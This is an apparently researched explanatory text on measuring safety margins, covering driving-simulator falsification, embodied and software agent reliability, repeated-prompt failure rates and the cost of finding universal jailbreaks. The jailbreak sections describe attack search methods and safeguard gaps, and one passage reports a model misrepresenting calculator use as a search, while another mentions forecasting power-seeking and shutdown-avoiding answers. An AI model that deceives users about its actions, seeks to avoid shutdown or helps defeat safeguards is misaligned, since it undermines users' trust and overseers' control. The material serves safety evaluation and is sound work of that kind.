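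The table also shows that a comfortable margin in one run may tell us little about the next. At 27 miles an hour, moving the other car from the right to the middle of the road changed the margin from 9 metres to −24. A search that repeatedly adjusts the scenario to reduce the margin works best when the margin shrinks gradually before a failure, but here it drops abruptly when the classifier's output changes. Searching for the classifier's mistakes separately avoids this problem.

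The negative values are harder to interpret. Taken literally, −24.60 means that the car ended up more than 24 metres past the point of impact, presumably because the simulation let it drive on through the obstacle. A negative value shows that the car crashed, but its size does not measure how severe the crash was.

In a second simulator, the camera had to detect cows. The researchers trained a small network on 800 road images, and it correctly classified 95% of the 200 they had held back for checking. They then varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and most of the misclassified images they tried led to a collision. The requirement was to keep the straight-line distance between car and cow above zero. This distance cannot be negative, so the margin shows how close the car came to a collision but is zero for every collision.

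The search, like an attack on an image classifier, gives only an upper limit on the margin. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division of the problem could support a proof, if a verifier could establish safety for both simplified models and then check the whole region of uncertainty.

### Requirements that mix units

The margin in the car example is in metres because the requirement concerns only distance. Many requirements concern several quantities. Suppose the car must always keep 2 metres clear and must never approach the car in front at more than 10 metres a second. The "and" rule takes the smaller of two numbers, one in metres and the other in metres per second, so the result has no meaningful unit. Worse, the choice of unit can change which run looks more dangerous:

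| Run | Smallest gap | Highest closing speed | Margin with metres and metres per second | Margin with centimetres and metres per second | Margin as a fraction of each limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 m | 9 m/s | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 2.5 m | 6 m/s | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |

Run B is closer to failure when distances are measured in metres, but run A is closer when they are measured in centimetres. Each run's verdict is the same in both units because changing the unit cannot change the margin's sign.

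The same problem can mislead a search. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. In STL this becomes "the engine is at or below 4,000, or the speed is above 20", and the "or" rule takes the larger margin. At 3,000 revolutions and a speed of 15, the margins are 1,000 and −5. The search uses only the 1,000, which no realistic change of speed will affect. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make that margin sixty times larger. Other researchers have replaced the maximum and minimum with sums and products, but this doesn't remove the problem.

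Zhang and colleagues address this by keeping the numbers separate. At each step, their program picks one part of the requirement and tries to lower that part's margin alone. It tries each part but favours those whose margins have fallen furthest compared with their own earlier values, so it only ever compares metres with metres. The results hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues changed the units. Their program also outperformed Breach, the search tool that Dreossi and colleagues used, on standard problems where units caused little trouble.

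This helps a tester find failures, but it does not produce a single margin to report for a run. To get one, the tester can divide each quantity by its limit, as in the last column of the table. Run A reached 90% of its permitted speed, so its margin is 0.10. This margin doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on the limits. Being 10% below a speed limit may be more or less dangerous than being 25% above a minimum gap, and the tester needs knowledge of cars to decide which. Reporting the two margins separately avoids this comparison.

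### Household robots under rising stress

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a body, real or simulated. In many recent designs, a language model plans the agent's actions. Researchers usually score these agents by the share of tasks they complete, so a robot that fetches a cup directly gets the same score as one that drops it twice and replans for ten minutes before delivering it.

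*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tests ten agent designs on 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding, handling and carrying objects. The researchers disturbed the runs by changing physical conditions, the state of objects and the wording of instructions, and varied the severity from 0 to 1. They leave the full specification of the disturbances to a code repository, and the paper doesn't explain what a severity of 0.5 means in practice.

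Their measure of recovery is a cost instead of a time:

recovery cost = (1/W) × Σ (duration of the step / normal duration) × g

The sum runs from the step where the robot departs from normal execution to the step where it returns to normal execution. W is the work that normally remains at the point of disturbance. The intensity g combines extra planning, extra physical effort, and lost progress or added risk. It counts only the excess over undisturbed runs at the same stage, scaled by how much these quantities usually vary. If W is 10 and the robot spends five steps of normal length at an intensity of 2, the result is 5 × 2 / 10 = 1. Like the loss-of-resilience integral for hospitals, this measure combines the size and duration of a disruption.

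Among tasks that the robots completed, the average recovery cost rose from 11.6 in undisturbed runs to 36.3 in disturbed ones. Two of the designs, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed almost the same share of tasks, 56.3% and 55.8%, but their recovery costs were 57.3 and 11.9. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost, 6.5, but completed only 38.5% of its tasks, so a low recovery cost isn't sufficient by itself.

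The researchers measure the margin under stress by comparing five quantities with fixed limits: progress, completed conditions of the task, recovery cost, instability and safety violations. They convert each quantity to a unitless ratio that equals 1 at the limit and is higher when the robot does better. The margin for a single run is the smallest ratio minus 1, which matches the "and" rule in STL.

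For a whole family of tasks, they take a value near the worst result for each quantity, then average the lowest few ratios instead of using the smallest, which they consider too rigid. But with averaging, a high ratio for one quantity can offset a low ratio for another. Suppose the ratios are 0.8, 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 2. The smallest gives a margin of −0.2, a failure, while the average of the lowest two gives +0.05, a pass. If the 0.8 is for safety violations, the robot has exceeded the permitted number and still has a positive margin.

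The researchers call the highest severity at which this margin is not negative the stress capacity. It measures the distance to failure in units of severity. CoPAL had the highest, at 0.85, and a design called AgentEvolver the lowest, at 0.21. Under this definition, a robot can fail at a severity below its stress capacity. If the margin is negative at 0.4 and positive again at 0.6, the stress capacity is at least 0.6, even though the robot fails at 0.4. The stress capacity also depends on the limits that define "acceptable" performance. CycleVLA had a stress capacity of 0.72 but completed only 22.2% of its tasks, so "acceptable" cannot mean that the robot usually finishes the job.

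As severity rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the margin shrank and recovery cost increased. The rank correlation between severity and recovery cost was 0.82, where 1 would mean recovery cost rose with every increase in severity. This correlation is good evidence that the measure responds to stress, but it doesn't show how steeply recovery cost rises, or whether a robot with a high recovery cost in simulation is more likely to fail in a real house. The researchers leave tests on physical robots to future work.

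They also tried to improve each property in turn, and improving one often worsened another. A change that helped robots cope with severe stress raised a completion score from 0.83 to 0.92 but also raised recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. Holling's ranchers made the reverse trade, gaining steady output but losing the ability to survive a drought.

### Which measures of agent reliability are margins

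Software agents also act in many steps. A language model reads a request, calls tools such as a web browser or a booking database, and decides what to do next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

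The study's twelve measures fall into four groups:

| Group | What it measures | Relation to a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five identical runs agree in outcome, actions and cost | None, since an agent that always fails has a perfect score for outcomes |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy | Similar to basin size, but relative to normal accuracy |
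| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | None, though it can help a user decide when to check the result |
| Safety | The share of tasks without a broken rule, and how serious the broken rules were | A pass rate and a severity grade |

Two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on τ-bench most still could not identify which of their answers were wrong. The most common rule violations on τ-bench were incorrect charges and refunds. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

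Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the scales. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while robustness ranges only from 0.84 to 0.99. The least accurate agent already scores 0.92 for robustness, so a third of the overall reliability score has almost no room to improve. The lack of progress in consistency is a more convincing sign of trouble. GPT-5.5, for example, scores 0.61 for consistency on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page.

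Robustness comes closest to a margin, but it divides accuracy under disturbance by normal accuracy, which removes the information about how near the agent is to failing. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists 20.5% accuracy in customer service and a robustness of 0.98. The agent fails four tasks in five, and disturbances make little difference to that. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists a higher accuracy of 60.3% but a lower robustness of 0.92. GPT-5.2's score for reworded requests is 0.872, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 53%, still far above Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy without disturbances. A user who wants to know whether an agent will cope needs its accuracy under disturbance rather than the ratio.

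The disturbances were also mild. Most agents scored close to 1 on tool faults, which the researchers introduced in 20% of calls. But in their published procedure, the test program then makes up to three attempts to repair each fault, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would face an error in about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their disturbances cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

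Rabanser and colleagues leave recovery time out of their study because they regard it as a property of the servers, not the agent. They also leave out deliberate attacks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, include recoverability among the properties to measure. They add that any change to a model, prompt or tool can invalidate earlier evidence, so engineers have to retest the parts it affects.

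The study's test tools could measure a distance to failure with little extra work. They can already reword requests and change data formats at several strengths, but the main results use one setting of each. A tester could raise the strength step by step and record where accuracy falls below a stated limit. Tool faults would be the easiest to start with, because their strength can be measured as the share of calls that fail.

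## Repeated prompts: failure rates behind a passed test

A software agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at the same task in the next, because the program that runs a language model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities the model computes. A safe answer is one of many possible answers, so it is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

The temperature setting controls how randomly the program chooses each word. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 9,999 times in 10,000, and otherwise begins to comply. The odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T, so at temperature 0.5 the model begins to comply only about once in 100 million replies. At temperature 0 the program always chooses the most probable word, so in theory the answer never changes.

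### What a clean record proves

Suppose each answer fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failure in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works well once n is above about 30.

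| Answers without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would still fail about 100 times in a million. Public benchmarks are far too small to rule out a failure rate that low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that fails once in 1,000 answers. Such a model has a 73% chance of completing StrongREJECT, a common set of 313 harmful requests, without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 requests, but the largest set in the paper's comparison has 2,100.

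The limit applies only to what the tester sampled. If 300 answers to one prompt are all safe, the limit is 1% for that prompt. If the tester instead draws 300 prompts at random from real use and gets one safe answer to each, the limit is 1% for the average request. Any single prompt could still fail up to 95% of the time.

This makes developers' published zeros hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares one early result of zero or nearly zero from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google made between 5 and 30 attempts per task, depending on the task's complexity. None of these counts can simply be used as n in the formula. A "0%" reported without a number of trials may also have been rounded down from a small number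 of failures.

Combining safeguards helps less than it seems. Suppose a harmful answer reaches the user only if two filters both miss it, and each filter has passed 300 tests without a failure. Multiplying the two 1% limits on their failure rates gives 1 in 10,000, but this assumes the filters fail independently, and they may well miss the same unusual requests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that does not need this assumption. It gives 0.5% here, the same limit as 600 tests of the whole system without a failure.

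### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent each StrongREJECT request to five open models 10,000 times at temperature 1. They did not add jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) to the requests. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. For comparison, they took a single answer to each request at temperature 0.

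| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 would look almost the same after a single try, but after 10,000 tries they are 47 points apart. The two columns differ in temperature as well as number of tries, so part of the increase in each row may come from the higher temperature.

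With so many answers, rare mistakes by the judge matter too. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. This judge must have been more accurate, because it flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Its errors can't explain most of the differences between models unless it makes more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

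*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Temperature made little difference to three of the models, but GPT-OSS-20B failed in about 8% of answers at temperature 0 and about 3% at 0.8, so the least random setting is not always the safest.

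In a benchmark-style test with three answers per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 0.978. With 100 answers per prompt, their failure rates were far apart, but by how much depended on the definition of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and those without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
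| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater attributes the contrast with the benchmark scores to the number of repeats, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because more repeats make an average more precise without pushing it up or down. Even under the benchmark's scoring rules, the answers in the longer test would score about 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.88 for Gemma, below the benchmark scores of 0.989 and 0.978. In a shorter report on the same framework, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), three answers per prompt already gave failure rates of 7% to 11% for three models and about 32% for the fourth. Repetition is useful because it shows which prompts fail occasionally and how often. According to the shorter report, most estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers, which is enough to measure failure rates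 of several percent but not rare failures.

### Estimating the rate before a failure occurs

A tester with access to a model's weights can do better than wait for a rare failure. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The unsafe version complies much more often. They sample k answers from it and correct for the difference:

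failure rate ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p_original(x) / p_unsafe(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the answer x is harmful and 0 if not, and the two probabilities are the chances that the original and the unsafe version give exactly that answer. Suppose 300 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original is 6,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is then 0.6/6,000, or 1 in 10,000, even if the tester never saw the original fail. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. But the estimate will usually be too low if the original can fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does.

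A developer also needs to know how bad the worst prompt that users send will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a much smaller test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. A pass-fail test treats two prompts alike if neither has produced a harmful answer, though their elicitation probabilities may be 1 in a million and 1 in 100. To measure very small probabilities without sampling, they mostly calculate the probability of one fixed harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the words before it.

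They then convert each p to a score and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

score = −ln(−ln p)

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

On this line, one prompt in n has at least the given score. The line follows from extreme value theory if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, which engineers also use for yearly maximum loads. Extending it to a larger n gives the forecast. In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. If that factor is two thirds, for example:

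| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failure, but the trend shows the margin of safety shrinks as use grows.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and the versions of them before safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 others, it was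 that close 86% of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

A model can word the same instructions in many ways, so checking for one fixed sentence misses the other wordings. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that would indicate the instructions. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half were right 75% of the time. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the prompts were 100,000 sets of developer instructions. When no set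 in the test gave the bad option a probability above one half, the forecast for the worst set was off by 0.14 on average.

Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, to measure how close it is to failing. In their experiments, they extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source.

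### Distance from an internal boundary

Researchers can also look for signs of a near failure inside the model. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied why three open models refused 88% of harmful requests in widely used languages but only 44% in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Khmer. They trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations. When it labelled a request harmful, they changed the activations to make refusal more likely.

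This intervention corrected many failures but not all. The prompts that the models still didn't refuse were, on average, closer to the classifier's boundary than those it corrected. The average distances were 0.28 for the uncorrected prompts and 0.55 for the corrected ones in Gemma-2-9B, 0.32 and 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.32 and 0.39 in Llama-3.1-8B. The units differ between models, so these numbers don't show which model is safest.

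A distance like this would give a margin for every prompt without repeated sampling. But the boundary is the researchers' classifier's, and may not be where the model stops refusing. The classifier had correctly labelled 68% of the prompts that Qwen2.5-7B still failed to refuse, compared with 50% for Llama-3.1-8B and 6% for Gemma-2-9B. The distance is therefore a plausible warning sign for Gemma-2-9B, where most of the remaining failures were the classifier's mistakes, but a poor one for Qwen2.5-7B.

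### When a failure rate is a margin

If the disturbances are the prompts and the model's random choice of words, the failure rate is one minus the basin size. It becomes a safety margin once someone states the highest rate they will tolerate. A developer who tolerates ten failures per million requests and measures one per million has a tenfold margin. This margin does not measure the distance to failure, which is the smallest change to a prompt that would cause one. That distance matters most when someone is deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards.

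The rate, like any basin size, also depends on the set of disturbances. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated failure rate for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but 19% for the worst rewording. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) treat a failure probability as a property of the model together with the prompt distribution. Their estimates of how often 12 models give extremely long answers to artificial prompts varied substantially with how the prompts were generated. These estimates can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but they do not predict how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

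The most direct remedy is to draw the prompts from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the last answer from past ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write it again. The share of bad answers is the forecast of the new model's rate after release. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate, but the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which is still five failures in a million messages.

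In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare forecast and actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as in the previous model. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think this error came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so a forecast can be wrong even when it uses the right prompts.

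Calculator hacking first appeared in an earlier model, GPT-5.1. A forecast based on known kinds of misbehaviour could not have included it. Jones and colleagues' line, for example, describes one behaviour that the tester has already defined. OpenAI reports that an automated search through the simulated answers would have found it before release. When such a search finds nothing new, statistics can still put an upper limit on how common an unseen kind of failure could be. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) derives such limits for the most common category missing from a sample. For a language model, these limits hold only if the people or programs checking the answers would have recognised the new failure and later users send similar prompts.

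## Jailbreaks: the hours and dollars needed to defeat a model's safeguards

Testers measure how far a model is from failing against an attacker by how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, in hours or dollars. They measure work because nobody has a good unit for the distance between two prompts.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading AI companies by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that defeats a model's safeguards across most harmful requests of a given kind. A pass-fail test that required a model to have no universal jailbreaks would fail all of these systems, so it would not distinguish between them.

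### Expert time

UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two models released six months apart on requests about biological misuse. The older model took 10 minutes because a publicly known method still worked on it. The newer one took more than 7 hours because the experts had to develop a new method. The two attacks worked about equally well, so a pass-fail test would have failed both models and would not have shown the fortyfold increase in effort. That ratio is rough because it compares only one time for each model, and luck affects how long a search takes.

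It is also not typical of the field. UK AISI found large differences by provider, subject and access:

- Some recent models fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours on the same subject.
- A single model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology, because developers build some of their monitoring programs for one subject only. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak at all.
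- Models with open weights, which anyone can download, fell very quickly. Their users can switch off the monitors and cheaply remove the model's training to refuse.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into their defences.

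In 2026 UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request in the set OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error kept UK AISI from checking the final version, so the six hours apply to an earlier configuration than the one released. They also can't be ranked against the 7 hours for biology, because the subject is different.

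### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures the effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 complete attacks. A program chose the combinations at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced tester chose them for the other 500.

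The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 on each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the team first tried every attack on 8 requests per subject. If an attack worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests on one subject.

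For comparison, Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if at least one reply was harmful.

| Model | Requests answered without a jailbreak, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 (estimate) |
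| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 (estimate) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

A benchmark of plain requests would have scored GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same. Under attack they were far apart.

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, however, and may not care whether there are 18 or 63. Timm and colleagues therefore also model the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success:

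cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success × correction for near-duplicates

The modelled attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A candidate that passes this screen gets 103 attempts in all, enough to establish with reasonable confidence that it works on at least 75% of requests. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in five passes the screen. The average candidate takes 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts and costs 54 cents. If one candidate in 100 is a universal jailbreak, the attacker can expect to spend $54 to find one. The correction raises this figure if the successful candidates are mostly variants of one idea, because the model then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

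By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had one in biology. Both methods put the models in the same order, but they rank Grok's subjects differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as the cheapest subject, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. By the single-success method, cyber is the most expensive of the four subjects, at $206. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may be near-duplicates, which would lower the average cost but not the cost of finding the first.

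A new version of a model can also become harder to jailbreak on one subject and easier on another. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5.

### Why $14,200 is a lower bound

Because no universal jailbreak was found, the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead apply the rule of three, which also sets the upper limit on a failure rate when no failures have been observed. They assume that up to three successes could have been expected in the pool, and calculate that finding one would then cost $14,200. The true cost could be much higher, and there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind to find.

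The bound depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 bound in biology, where they also had no universal jailbreaks. Claude Fable 5 could be a hundred times as hard to break as GPT-5.6 Sol, or the reverse, and the leaderboard would show a tie. Many jailbreaks could also exist even though the test found none. If 1,000 random combinations of techniques all fail, up to 0.3% of combinations could still work. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could work.

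FAR.AI puts the gap between the models at more than a hundredfold, but that figure compares the $58 average with a bound from the other method. The gap is smaller if the attacker skips the screening and makes all 103 attempts on every candidate, because breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro in cyber then costs $6,200, almost half the bound.

The $14,200 bound looks too high for an attacker who screens candidates. It is the same with or without screening, but an attacker who screens would drop nearly every candidate after 8 attempts and skip the other 95. By the formula, the bound should fall to about $1,100. That is still above every cost found for Gemini and Grok with screening, so the models' ranking doesn't change.

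Grading is another source of error. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, decided whether each attack had worked, and FAR.AI team members checked 600 of the answers by hand. The model wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average. This may partly explain why Grok and Gemini had no universal jailbreaks in biology, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the same grader counted ten for Grok 4.3.

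The successful jailbreaks that the grader missed probably don't explain the gap between the models. In a random sample of 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, human checkers found none that the grader had missed.

### Two results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model family, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing the cyber safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI improved the safeguards after each round. Some of the jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Days later, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak.

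| | UK AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Developed by experts for this system | Fixed in advance and the same for every model |
| Feedback | The safety monitor's reasoning and verdicts, as they happened | None used to adjust an attack |
| Other access | The exact wording of the safety policy | The ordinary paid service |
| Version | Successive versions up to the launch | The released version |
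| Result | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | No universal jailbreak on any subject |

Both results can be true because the attackers were different. An expert who sees why an attempt failed can correct the next one, which a fixed attack can't do. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target because running them at this scale would have cost too much, though they expect those methods to work best against the strongest models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says the leaderboard is not the hardest possible test.

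The result also depends on which version was tested. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. The institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

A real attacker probably falls between the two. Outsiders can't read the monitor's reasoning, so they may need longer than UK AISI's experts did, but they can adapt after each refusal. A skilled person could therefore spend less than $14,200. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400.

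The attacker's skill made a large difference even within FAR.AI's test. About 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 46% of those the expert built from the same techniques. As with image classifiers, a random search greatly overstates the margin against a skilled attacker. For Gemini and Grok, however, the random attacks succeeded most on largely the same subjects as the expert's attacks (rank correlation 0.93), so they did locate the weak subjects.

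A tester can state the attacker's effort as part of the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports robustness as a function of the number of attempts an attacker gets. The model counts as robust only if it gives no unsafe help in any of those attempts, and the attacker can adjust during a conversation. As with repeated prompts, two models that look alike after one attempt can differ widely in robustness after many. These results cover the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in use.

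### What hours and dollars leave out

Most of the work of discovering a jailbreak is done only once. If an expert spends seven hours developing a method that 1,000 people then use, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. The 10 minutes for the older model in UK AISI's comparison show the same effect, since they cover finding and applying a known method but not the work of discovering it. Expert time therefore measures the safety margin against the first attacker and can greatly overstate the margin against later attackers who reuse the method.

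Developers can restore some of the margin by blocking a method once it circulates. Timm and colleagues therefore expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well, so they adapted their techniques instead of copying them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know of, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Developers can't make such fixes to copies of open-weight models that others have already downloaded.

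The hours and dollars needed to defeat a model's safeguards should fall over time, even if the model stays the same, as attackers get better tools and share methods. A single measurement doesn't show this change, so a figure from July 2026 needs a date and, after a while, a new test.

The dollar figures can also understate how hard a real attack would be. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous help, so an attacker may lose access before finding a working jailbreak. The price of queries also excludes the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore presents the dollar figures as a measure of difficulty, not a market price.

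A jailbreak can also succeed without leading to harm. UK AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because its measure of compliance does not capture whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it. Timm and colleagues did not test accuracy either. Their grader compared each answer with a list of harmful details they had extracted from the answers of another jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an answer could match the list and still be wrong.

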